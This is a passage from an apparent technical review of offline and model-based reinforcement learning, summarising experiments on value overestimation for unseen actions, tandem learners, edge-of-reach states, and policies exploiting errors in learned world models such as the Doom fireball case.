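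The certification method in *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading, because it requires a fixed number of samples from every state-action pair, and an offline learner can't collect samples of pairs missing from its log. By the paper's formula, bounding the error at 0.01 with 95% confidence in a task with three states and two actions takes about 41,000 samples of each pair.

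Zhu and colleagues also prove that it may be impossible to tell from an agent's own record why it did badly. The agent may have planned poorly, or its model may have been wrong about an action it never tried. They construct worlds that produce identical records but in which poor planning accounts for different shares of the loss, and the model can be exact on everything the agent did. If the total loss is 10 coins, any method that estimates the planner's share from the record has an average error of at least 5 coins in some of these worlds, which is no better than always guessing 5.

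There is a way to get guarantees without δ. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, start from an exact identity:

value in reality − value in the model = h × (average one-step error along the policy's real path)

Here each one-step error matters only through its effect on the reward and on the model's value for the next state. Errors at state-action pairs the policy never visits don't count. If the policy's concentrability coefficient is C, the average size of these errors along its path is at most C times the average over the dataset, so test error is informative about well-covered policies. As with value estimates, this guarantee does not hold for a policy that presses the untried button B.

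### How often the order is wrong

Bhamidipaty and colleagues name three limits of their work. It covers only finite sets of states and actions, its main definition counts reversals that are too small or rare to matter, and it leaves the case of finite policy sets unresolved. Zhu and colleagues' results also show that an arbitrarily small error δ can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions, while a model with the maximum δ of 1 can value every policy correctly. The latter can happen, for example, if the model always predicts the wrong one of two states that lead to the same rewards.

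Ariq and Ahmad reply most directly to the pessimistic reading. They subtract their identity for one policy from their identity for another and show that errors common to both cancel. A model that undervalues every policy by 20 coins therefore still ranks them correctly.

They tested this on two simulated movement tasks, with 45 trained policies for each and rollouts of 500 steps. The rank correlations between the model and the simulator (Kendall's τ) were 0.962 and 0.800, so the model put roughly 2% and 10% of policy pairs in the wrong order. This is compatible with the theorem, which requires only one such pair. The test was also much easier than button B, because the model had learned from 500,000 pooled transitions that probably covered these policies fairly well.

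Choosing the policy with the highest predicted return is riskier than choosing between an average pair of policies, because a larger pool offers more chances to pick an overestimate. When Ariq and Ahmad increased the pool from 8 to 32 candidates, the loss from choosing the top-predicted policy rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale on the harder task, though it fell on the easier one. Further training against the fixed model lowered the real return on both tasks but did not raise the predicted return on average, so the policies got worse without the inflated predictions expected from model exploitation.

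## Experiments on value estimates for actions missing from the data

Ariq and Ahmad saw no inflated predictions, but when a learner estimates Q-values directly, the maximum in the Bellman target is a built-in source of inflation. Experiments can measure how large this error gets in trained networks and how much of their bad behaviour it explains.

### From a small error to a large one

Suppose a state offers ten actions, all equally valuable and none of them in the data. A network estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten exceeds the true value by about 1.54 on average. This average overestimate is 0.56 with two actions and 2.5 with a hundred.

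The Bellman target passes this bias back to the previous state, multiplied by γ. If the network's estimates for unseen actions there rise by the same amount, the next maximum adds another 1.54 on top. The bias b stops growing when

b = γ(b + 1.54), so b = 1.54γ/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.99, the bias b is about 152. If rewards are at most 1 per step, no true value can exceed 100, so the bias alone is larger than any possible value. At γ = 0.9, the bias is about 14 and the limit is 10.

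In practice, similar actions tend to have similar errors, which reduces the bias. If all ten errors were identical, there would be no bias on average. The calculation also assumes that estimates for unseen actions rise along with those for recorded ones. This often happens in a network, because all the estimates depend on the same weights, but not in a table, where a missing entry keeps its initial value.

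*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting loop, in which raising the value of a recorded action can also raise the value of the unseen action used in its training target, which then raises the target again. For example, suppose a network always values some unseen action in the next state 10% above the recorded one. At γ = 0.99, each round of updates multiplies the estimate by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089, and after a hundred rounds it is about 5,000 times as large. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 0.99, so with a reward of 1 per step the estimate settles, but at 100 instead of 10.

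### Two learners with the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues looked for this effect in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. Their agents used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network estimates Q-values and another learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates. One agent collected data by acting in the simulator. A second agent trained on that data with the same algorithm, without acting in the simulator itself.

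The experiments used three kinds of dataset, or batch. The "final buffer" batch contained everything the first agent did in a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety. The "concurrent" batch was a growing record on which both agents trained at the same time. The "imitation" batch contained a million steps by an expert agent.

The second agent did much worse than the first on all three tests. Its value estimates were unstable or grew without bound, while the first agent's were stable in the concurrent test. That test is the most informative because the two agents had the same algorithm and data but different initial networks, and only one of them chose the actions. The performance gap appeared in every trial.

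The expert data didn't help either. The second agent soon began to choose actions that the expert never took, and its estimates diverged quickly.

These results were a surprise in 2018 because researchers called such algorithms "off-policy", meaning that they could in principle learn from data from any source. In practice, the data had nearly always come from recent versions of the agent being trained.

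Missing actions are one possible cause of the error, and Fujimoto and colleagues list two others. The data may have too few samples of random outcomes, and the training loss gives most weight to whatever is common in the data rather than to what the new policy does. The three comparisons don't separate the effects of these causes.

### Keeping to recorded actions

Their cure is to take the maximum only over actions that the data contain for the next state:

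r + γ max Q(s′,a′), over those a′ for which (s′,a′) is in the data

In the earlier example, the high estimate for the untried action B raised the target to 19, but now the target is 5.5. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the world is deterministic and the data consist of unbroken trajectories, the learned policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy from every recorded state. The proof requires determinism so that a single record of a state-action pair is enough to know its outcome.

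A robot's actions are continuous, so the same action almost never occurs twice. The practical algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), therefore trains one network to generate actions similar to those in the data and a second to adjust each proposal by at most Φ. The agent takes the adjusted proposal with the highest Q-value. With one proposal and Φ = 0, BCQ reduces to imitation. As the number of proposals grows and Φ approaches the full range of actions, BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning.

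BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task, and its value estimates stayed stable. Only plain imitation beat BCQ, and only on the expert data. Fujimoto and colleagues also tried a harder dataset of 100,000 steps from an expert that took random actions 30% of the time and added noise to the rest. BCQ did much better than the noisy expert, while DDPG and plain imitation did poorly.

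The divergence disappeared once the learner kept to actions similar to those in the data, which is good evidence for the diagnosis. But BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### The tandem experiments

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) extended the concurrent test to 57 Atari video games. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein. It linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went, and only the one in control developed adequate vision.

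In the tandem version, an active agent plays the game and learns from the resulting data, while a passive agent learns from the same batches in the same order. The two agents have the same architecture but start with different random weights. Both use a form of Q-learning in which a network outputs one value per joystick action. The active agent takes the action with the highest value, except for a small fraction of random moves.

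The passive agent usually failed to learn to play well from data that were sufficient for the active one. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent took, but their values for other actions were less closely related. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over the 57 games.

Strong and growing overestimation appeared in only about 12 of the 57 games, so a learner can fail without greatly overestimating values. If action A is worth 5.0 and action B is worth 4.8, overestimating B by 0.3 is enough to make the learner choose B. A few such mistakes can take it into situations that the active agent never encountered.

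Ostrovski and colleagues considered three contributing factors: bootstrapping, the data distribution, and the way networks generalise. They varied each in turn.

| Change | Effect on the passive agent's shortfall |
|---|---|
| Passive agent uses the active agent's targets | Slightly smaller |
| Active agent makes more random moves | Smaller |
| Game sometimes ignores the chosen action and repeats the last one | Little change |
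| Passive agent samples from a longer history | Somewhat smaller, mostly delayed |
| 10–20% of training data from the passive agent's own play | Much smaller |
| 50% from its own play | None |
| Passive agent trains more on each batch | Larger |
| Only the last network layer learns passively | None |

The first row is the main evidence on bootstrapping. When the passive network was trained on the active agent's targets, it no longer overestimated values compared with the active network, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. The passive network can therefore fail without bootstrapping, although bootstrapping amplifies the errors, as in the calculation that turned 1.54 into 152.

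In the rows about randomness, random moves by the agent helped because they added actions that would otherwise be missing from the data. Randomness in the game itself added variety but no new actions, and it made little difference.

In a variant called the forked tandem, Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent, copied it, and froze the original. The original kept playing, and the copy kept training on the resulting data. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. This collapse is harder to attribute to other causes, because the copy started out playing well and had an unlimited supply of examples of good play. When the copy instead trained on a fixed set of data from several successive versions of the agent, its performance collapsed in a similar way, but more slowly.

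They repeated the forked test without the maximum, training the copy only to estimate the frozen policy's value. They then removed bootstrapping as well and trained the copy on the total rewards that actually followed. The copy learned accurate values for the actions the frozen agent usually took, but it sometimes overestimated the values of unusual actions. A policy that chose actions by these estimates did just as badly as before.

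This limits the benefit of removing the maximum only from training. Gulcehre and colleagues' method learns the value of the behaviour policy and takes a maximum only once, when the agent starts to act. They report that it reduces overestimation by orders of magnitude. They did not consider this sufficient, so they added a penalty that ranks unseen actions below recorded ones from successful episodes. The forked tandem results support that decision, because even a single maximum can select an action whose estimated value was never checked against data.

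The evidence that the networks contribute is less direct. In simple control tasks, the gap was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones. The last row of the table is also consistent with a network effect, since a passive agent that shares all but one layer with the active agent is limited in how differently it can generalise.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution without strong regularisation. This conjecture goes beyond their experiments, which mostly used a replay buffer of the last million steps. They note that Agarwal and colleagues had strong results in 2020 with the full 200 million steps of a training run, and they suspect that the size of the dataset explains the difference.

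Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, ran tandem experiments on 31 simulated tasks with agents that practise inside a learned world model. The passive agents again generally did worse than the active ones. An offline agent recovered the active agent's performance after extra interaction equal to about 6% of its dataset, which agrees with the Atari result that a modest share of self-generated data helps a great deal.

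Online agents can also have this problem temporarily. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) found that when they gave an online agent's Q-network a larger input that depended on the action, its value estimates sometimes jumped and its rewards dropped at the same time. New experience eventually corrected the estimates, and limiting targets to the range of values found in the data kept the estimates stable in the meantime.

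### Values at the edge of the action space

Researchers still design algorithms to handle unseen actions. For example, in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) attribute overestimation mainly to these actions. A 2025 measurement shows more concretely where a Q-network's highest values lie.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) uses datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection of offline learning tasks. For each dataset, it trains a Q-network using only recorded actions in the targets, then searches for the actions with the highest Q-values. The table gives the average size of these actions as a fraction of the largest possible size. A value near 1 means nearly every motor is at full power.

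| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, moderately skilled policy | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand with a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The paper's explanation is that common networks extrapolate almost linearly beyond their data. Suppose the recorded actions use between 20% and 60% of a motor's power, and the estimated value rises by 1 for every additional 10%. If this trend continues, the estimated value at full power is 4 higher than for any action in the data. With many motors, an upward slope for just one is enough to move the maximum away from the data.

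Layer normalisation, which limits how large a network's outputs can get by rescaling the signals inside it, barely changed the result. The highest value can still be at the edge even when its size is limited. The paper therefore pushes values down outside the data in two ways. It combines layer normalisation with larger rewards, and it penalises actions far beyond what the robot can physically do.

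The table shows that the networks extrapolate upwards, but not that the extreme actions are bad, since full power is sometimes the best choice. In the paper's toy example, the true function keeps rising with distance from the centre, while the training data stop at half the range. A network that predicts low values beyond the data is therefore more cautious there but less accurate. The remedy, like other forms of pessimism, replaces one untested guess about these values with another that the designer prefers.

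### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) show in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can succeed with wrong values, so success is not evidence that its values are right. They trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them with rewards that were all zero, random, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. On some datasets these agents did well by the true reward, and on Hopper they often beat both the behaviour policy and plain imitation of it. In a few cases they beat agents trained with the correct rewards.

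The explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. When all rewards are zero, every recorded action looks equally good. Pessimism then makes the learner prefer actions that keep it inside the data for a long time. Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, and the longer ones tend to have higher returns. A policy that stays within the data therefore has to avoid falling, and it often moves forward as well. (For the tests with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the final step of each fall, so the data contained no fallen robots.)

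They illustrate this with a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava, while the agent could stay at the key forever. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic method, described earlier, learned to reach the key under all three kinds of wrong reward. An agent trained to imitate the recordings failed because it copied the bad ones along with the good ones.

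The effect disappears when the data lack this bias. In HalfCheetah, another D4RL robot, every recording lasts 1,000 steps whether the robot does well or badly. In most cases there, agents trained with wrong rewards roughly matched imitation at best. They also did worse than agents trained with correct rewards on Hopper and Walker2d datasets that mixed many policies, because there were many ways to stay within the data and only some were good. The effect also depends on the algorithm. CQL, a popular pessimistic method, failed almost completely on Walker2d with wrong rewards.

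Li and colleagues suggest measuring this bias in a dataset by training agents on wrong rewards. The score is the best possible return divided by the gap between that return and the lowest return among these agents. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst agent gets 80, the score is 100/20 = 5. If the worst agent gets 0, the score is 1. A high score means an algorithm could do well on the dataset without learning much from its rewards.

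This is consistent with the experiments on overestimation. BCQ and the pessimistic agents both benefit from staying near the data, and the tandem agents fail because nothing keeps them near it. But a good score on such a dataset can't show that an algorithm has accurate values for missing actions, because the score may only reflect that the people who collected the data stopped recording when things went wrong.

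### The dispute over the main bottleneck

Accurate values may also matter less than researchers assumed. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained value functions and policies separately so that they could vary the amount of data for each. They combined three methods for learning values with three methods for turning values into a policy, in 15,488 runs across eight environments.

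The method for getting a policy from the values often mattered more than the method for learning them. One common method, AWR, copies recorded actions but gives exponentially more weight to those that look better than average. A few records can then dominate training, since one with weight e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 with weight e². The alternative, DDPG+BC, moves the policy towards actions with higher Q-values while penalising distance from the recorded ones. It beat or roughly matched AWR in 15 of 16 settings. On one simulated walking task with varied exploratory data, where both learned the values the same way, DDPG+BC scored 191 and AWR scored 99.

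DDPG+BC can also choose actions somewhat outside the range of the recorded ones, which AWR can't, so some extrapolation seems useful.

The other bottleneck was unfamiliar states. Park and colleagues let offline agents continue training online in six tasks and compared their actions with those of an expert policy. In many of the tasks, the difference from the expert hardly changed on states in the dataset and shrank only on states the agents visited. This improvement best predicted the agents' performance. Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already do about as well as they can on familiar states. The measure is imperfect, because an agent can act well without acting like the expert.

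All three value-learning methods in the 2024 experiments avoid the maximum over unseen actions during training, so the results show what limits performance once that source of error is gone and don't refute the earlier diagnosis. Park and colleagues also advise collecting varied data, even if the actions in it are worse. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that variety can hurt, but that harm came with wrong rewards, while Park and colleagues' agents had the correct ones.

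Largely the same group later shifted its emphasis in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025). They generated datasets of up to a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual size, for four difficult simulated robot tasks. They removed goals that might require generalisation beyond the data and checked that data from the same source were sufficient to solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects. Even so, none of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, improved results on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

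Missing actions can't be the main explanation here, so Park and colleagues tested whether errors accumulate over long tasks. Their test task works like a combination lock. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered all the actions evenly. As the lock got longer, ordinary Q-learning got worse faster than a version that updates each value from the estimate 64 steps later. With 4,096 states, the ordinary version needs a chain of about 4,096 updates, and the other needs 64. If every update added an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the totals would be about 410 and 6.4.

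This makes value learning one of the main bottlenecks again, but for a different reason from the one Fujimoto and colleagues gave. Bootstrapping can accumulate errors even when every action is in the data. *Transitive RL* (2025) also counts this accumulation among the main obstacles in long tasks, but adds that longer updates make the estimates noisier, because total rewards over many steps vary more by chance. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that a longer update also brings the behaviour policy's mistakes into the estimate, because it follows the recorded actions for more steps. They also note that the values of early states can be badly wrong even when the training loss is small.

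## Experiments on policies trained inside learned dynamics models

A learner can try any action inside a world model, but this adds no evidence about actions missing from the data, because the model's predictions for those actions come from inductive bias. The experiments below test what happens when a learner trains a policy to score well under such predictions.

### Model bias in robot control

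Researchers in robot control called the problem model bias. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) credits the observation to 1997 papers by Schneider and by Atkeson and Santamaria, and to Deisenroth and Rasmussen's 2011 method, PILCO. PILCO models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which predicts a range of outcomes for each state and action. The range gets wider farther from the data, and a controller has to do well across it rather than just under a single best guess. PILCO learned to swing up a pendulum and ride a unicycle, but Gaussian processes require too much computation when there are many variables or long records.

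An ordinary neural network gives a single prediction with no estimate of its uncertainty. Kurutach and colleagues found that the basic method of fitting a network to the data and training a policy inside it was highly unstable on the harder simulated robots. The policies moved into regions with little data, where the network predicted better results than the policies would actually get.

The standard checks against overfitting didn't prevent this. A model with low error on held-out data can still be inaccurate outside the region the data covers. Testing the policy from new starting states inside the same model doesn't help much either, because the model tends to make the same mistakes there.

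### The Doom experiment

The best-known case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved at an average score of 750 over 100 games.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played by an agent that acted at random. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. Together the two networks form a simulated game. A small controller with 1,088 parameters learned to play entirely inside this simulation. An evolutionary optimiser tried many settings of these parameters and moved towards those that kept the player alive longest.

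In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing a single shot in some games. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in certain ways. No movement has this effect in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could exploit the simulation's mistakes. First, the trick took the simulation outside its training data, where its predictions were unreliable. Second, the controller received the prediction network's hidden state, the internal numbers that determine what the simulation does next. A player of the real game can't read the game's memory in this way, and this extra access made it easier for the controller to steer the simulation into errors.

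### Adding randomness

They then varied how random the simulation was. The prediction network gives several possible next frames, each with a weight. One might show a monster firing and another the monster standing still. The temperature, τ, controls how often unlikely outcomes occur. In the usual scheme, the program raises each weight to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. If firing has a weight of 10%, the chance of a shot is 10% at τ = 1, about 16% at τ = 1.3, and about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1.

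Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller at five temperatures and tested it in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was nearly perfect in the simulation but did no better in the real game than a random player, who averages 210.

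At τ = 0.1, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, so almost any policy gets a perfect score and the controller has nothing to learn from. This is a different failure from the trick, in which the simulation does produce fireballs and the agent removes them by moving in a particular way.

Randomness brings back the fireballs and disrupts tricks that depend on the simulation responding in exactly the right way. Suppose a trick needs ten favourable responses in a row. It works 35% of the time if each response has a 90% chance, but less than 1% of the time if each has a 60% chance. A policy that dodges fireballs loses much less because it can react to whatever happens.

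Too much randomness makes the simulation so hard that the controller learns less. At τ = 1.3, the controller's average score in the real environment fell, although its scores also varied much less from game to game.

This remedy has two weaknesses for anyone with only a fixed dataset. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by playing the real game. Someone who chose by the simulated score would have picked 0.10, which had the lowest real score of the five temperatures. The temperature also adds randomness everywhere, whether or not the data cover the situation. If a model assigns probability only to outcomes in which button B pays, reweighting those outcomes won't introduce the possibility that B pays nothing.

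The task was also simple enough that random play produced a usable dataset. Ha and Schmidhuber expect harder tasks to need repeated rounds of data collection, because an agent can reach some parts of the world only after it has learned to act well.

### Ensembles

Kurutach and colleagues tried to make predictions vary where the data don't determine what happens next. They trained an ensemble of networks on the same data, but each network started with different random weights and saw the examples in a different order. At every step of a simulated run, a randomly chosen network predicts the next state.

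Suppose one of five networks wrongly predicts that a certain movement makes the robot fly forward. A policy can benefit from this error for ten steps in a row only if the program picks that network every time, and the chance of that is about one in ten million. The policy therefore gains little from an error in a single network.

The program also uses the ensemble to determine when to stop training the policy. After every five updates, it tests the policy in each network separately, and it ends the round soon after the policy improves in fewer than 70% of them. With five networks, the policy must improve in at least four. After the round, the program collects more real data with the new policy and trains the networks again.

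Kurutach and colleagues report that, on standard simulated robot tasks, this method performed as well as the best methods without a model while using about a hundredth of the data. The figure is for the whole method, so it doesn't measure what the ensemble contributed. They also stopped computing the policy's gradients through the network, which is unstable over many steps, and used the networks only to generate simulated experience.

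An ensemble protects only against errors that its members don't share. If all five networks wrongly predict a reward for pressing B, neither the random choice nor the 70% rule will stop a policy from pressing it. In these experiments, the next round of real data could correct the mistake, but an offline learner collects no new data.

### Short rollouts

Janner and colleagues' method, MBPO, combines an ensemble with the short rollouts described earlier. It branches these rollouts off real states and keeps them short, so the model's errors have little time to build up. A Q-network estimates the value of everything after the last simulated step. Many previous methods started each rollout at the beginning of the task, so long tasks needed long rollouts, and researchers often tested these methods on shortened versions of the tasks.

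Janner and colleagues report that MBPO learned faster than earlier model-based methods and eventually matched the best model-free methods. They conclude that an ensemble with short rollouts is enough to prevent model exploitation.

Later measurements support this for the model's predicted rewards. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents on short rollouts from offline datasets and compared the average reward per step in the model with the true reward.

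| Dataset | Reward in the model | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

If the agents had found errors in the model that raised their rewards, the first column would be higher than the second. But on the Walker2d dataset, the estimated Q-values grew past ten billion. At γ = 0.99, a value that large would require rewards of about a hundred million per step.

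### A perfect model

Offline methods adopted MBPO's approach but used a fixed dataset instead of collecting new experience. The approach didn't work offline without changes, and researchers attributed this to errors in the learned dynamics model. Methods such as MOPO and MOReL therefore penalized actions whose outcomes the model was uncertain about.

Sims and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the model's errors. They replaced the learned model with the simulator that had produced the data and kept the rest of the procedure the same. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so all the penalties become zero and the methods that rely on them become the same algorithm, which meant one set of runs could test them all.

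The next table compares these runs with MOBILE, one of the best penalty methods, run with its usual learned model. A score of 100 is roughly expert level. "Medium" data come from a moderately skilled policy, "mixed" data from that policy's training, and "medium-expert" data from both that policy and an expert.

| Dataset | Learned model, with penalty | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
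| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

(The first figure for the true dynamics may be a misprint. The paper gives the same score for two HalfCheetah datasets, but the 7% fall it states for the first would mean a score of about 69.)

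The average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Sims and colleagues describe this as complete failure, which is true of five of the nine datasets. Scores hardly changed on two of the others and fell by between a fifth and a third on the remaining two.

### States at the edge of reach

Their explanation is that short rollouts end in states whose values the learner never trains. Suppose a corridor has ten numbered squares, the agent moves one square at a time, and the dataset contains only squares 1 to 5. Each rollout starts from a recorded square and lasts three steps. An agent that starts on square 5 and keeps moving right passes through 6 and 7 and ends on 8.

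No policy can reach square 8 before the last step, so the rollouts contain the move from 7 to 8 but no move from 8. The Bellman target for that move uses the estimated value of square 8, which no training example updates directly. Sims and colleagues call such a state edge-of-reach.

Suppose this corridor has no rewards, so every value should be zero, but the network starts with a value of 20 for square 8. At γ = 0.99, training raises the value of moving right to 19.8 in square 7, 19.6 in square 6 and 19.4 in square 5, so the agent learns to head for square 8. In a network, raising the value of square 7 can also raise that of square 8, so the estimates can keep growing, as they did with unseen actions in the model-free experiments.

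A perfect model doesn't help, because no rollout continues past square 8. A longer rollout would get no reward beyond that square, which would lower the estimate.

Sims and colleagues checked this in a simple task of moving an agent around a plane. They again used the true dynamics, but with rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training, and then the policy began to head for places it hadn't tried. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed. The final policy went to an arbitrary point at the edge regardless of the rewards.

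They then repeated the training with correct values filled in only at the edge-of-reach states. These were 0.4% of the states used in training, but correcting their values was enough for the agent to learn the task. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least in the simple task, because the intervention changed only the suspected cause.

In the robot tasks, nobody knows the correct values, so Sims and colleagues used a substitute called RAVL. It trains several Q-networks, usually ten, and uses their lowest estimate in the Bellman target. The networks tend to disagree at edge-of-reach states, where they were not trained, so the lowest estimate there is usually low. Over the nine datasets in the table, RAVL averaged 93.8 with the learned models and 96.0 with the true dynamics.

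### How much model error explains

The small difference between RAVL's two averages may be the most informative result in the paper. With RAVL's value estimates under control, policies trained in a perfect model averaged only about two points higher than those trained in a learned one. For these datasets, model errors seem to have been a minor problem, and the usual explanation for the basic recipe's failure was mostly wrong.

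Sims and colleagues argue that the uncertainty penalties worked by accident, because models tend to be less certain far from the data, where most edge-of-reach states also are. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's Q-networks was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets, which is consistent with the argument but too low to establish it. The sharp drop in scores when the penalties vanish is better evidence that they were doing something other than correcting for model error.

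The experiment was designed to test an explanation, and it shows that the recipe can fail without any model error. It doesn't reflect how people would use a perfect model, since they would run whole episodes instead of such short rollouts and have an ordinary online learning problem. In practice, though, a penalty that shrinks as models improve could stop protecting the agent from untrained values.

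The finding doesn't extend to every case of model exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had no Q-network, and the optimiser scored it by how long it survived in complete simulated games. No rollout ended in an untrained value estimate, so the disappearing fireballs can only have come from errors in the model. Sims and colleagues also say that learned models are highly accurate on the main benchmarks, and that model errors could matter more elsewhere.

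### Repairing a model with preferences

Randomness, ensembles and lowered value estimates all make a learner more cautious about predictions that may be wrong. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to correct the predictions themselves by asking people which of two simulated events looks more realistic. Most people can tell that an agent shouldn't walk through a wall, even if they couldn't supply more data.

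Language-model developers already use comparisons of this kind to train reward models, but their criterion is which output is better. In a maze, that criterion could make the problem worse, because a path through a wall reaches the goal sooner. RENEW therefore uses realism as the only criterion.

In their experiments, each comparison covers a single step. If the model gives the two outcomes probabilities p₁ and p₂, the method predicts that a person will choose the first with probability

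p₁/(p₁ + p₂)

For example, suppose the model gives a 60% chance that the agent passes through a wall and a 30% chance that it stays put. The predicted probability that a person will call staying put more realistic is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third. If the person chooses staying put, training raises its probability relative to that of passing through.

Each comparison provides little information. Starting with an untrained model, the basic method needed about a million comparisons to do as well as a model trained on 1,000 recorded steps. RENEW needs fewer because it starts with a trained model and collects comparisons mainly for situations where the predictions of an ensemble's members differ. The table shows the percentage of maze moves predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 comparisons.

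| Maze size | Before repair | Questions chosen evenly | Questions chosen by RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

However, on two simple control tasks with continuous states, evenly chosen questions worked better than targeted ones when each question compared only two outcomes.

In these experiments a program, rather than a person, answered the questions by checking each outcome against the true one, so every answer was correct and contained information from the real environment. The experiments measured the accuracy of predictions but did not train policies in the repaired models to see whether the policies still exploited errors. With four possible moves from each square, an error rate of 5% in a 20 × 20 maze could leave about 80 wrong moves, and a single one may be enough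 to give a planner a false short cut. The theorem that almost any imperfect model is exploitable also applies to repaired models.

Still, unlike the other approaches, this one can provide new evidence about an untried action, through people's answers. How far it generalises depends on what people know. They know that walls are solid, but most of them couldn't say which of two simulated responses to an untested drug is more realistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues target only obvious errors.

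Such errors do occur in much larger models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Motamed and others which found that large video-generating models still violate basic physical principles such as the solidity of objects. That study judged the videos and did not train policies inside the models, so it does not show how often a policy would exploit such errors.

### Predicted and actual returns

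A more direct test compares the return a model predicts with the return the agent gets. Spieler and Behnke (2026) did this in *Dream-MPC* for a planner that works inside a world model. At each step, the planner simulates a few short sequences of actions, adjusts the actions to raise the predicted return, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. It then plans again from the resulting state.

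Spieler and Behnke tested whether a planner that directly maximises a learned model's predictions readily exploits the model's errors, as one might expect. They used Acrobot Swingup, in which an agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. The world model learned from 64 × 64 pixel images, and the planner looked 15 steps ahead. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, they found only small differences between predicted and actual returns. They suggest that the short horizon limited the errors and that replanning at every step helped to correct them.

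This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task, and the agent performed poorly on it, with an average return of 147 out of a possible 1,000. Small differences are less impressive when returns are that low. The agent also collected new data throughout training, so it could correct predictions that had misled it. Spieler and Behnke say that models of other environments may be less accurate. In some of their other tests, planning further ahead made performance worse.

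A second experiment in the same paper shows that an agent's value estimates can be accurate for its own policy but inaccurate for another. Spieler and Behnke trained an agent to make a simulated dog run, using a learned policy without planning. Its value estimates were fairly accurate for its own behaviour. When the same Q-networks were applied to episodes played by a much better agent, they greatly underestimated the returns and gave nearly the same value to every episode, apparently because their training data contained no actions that good. When the first agent instead trained with a planner that tried a wider range of actions, its estimates for the better agent's episodes were still too low, but by much less.

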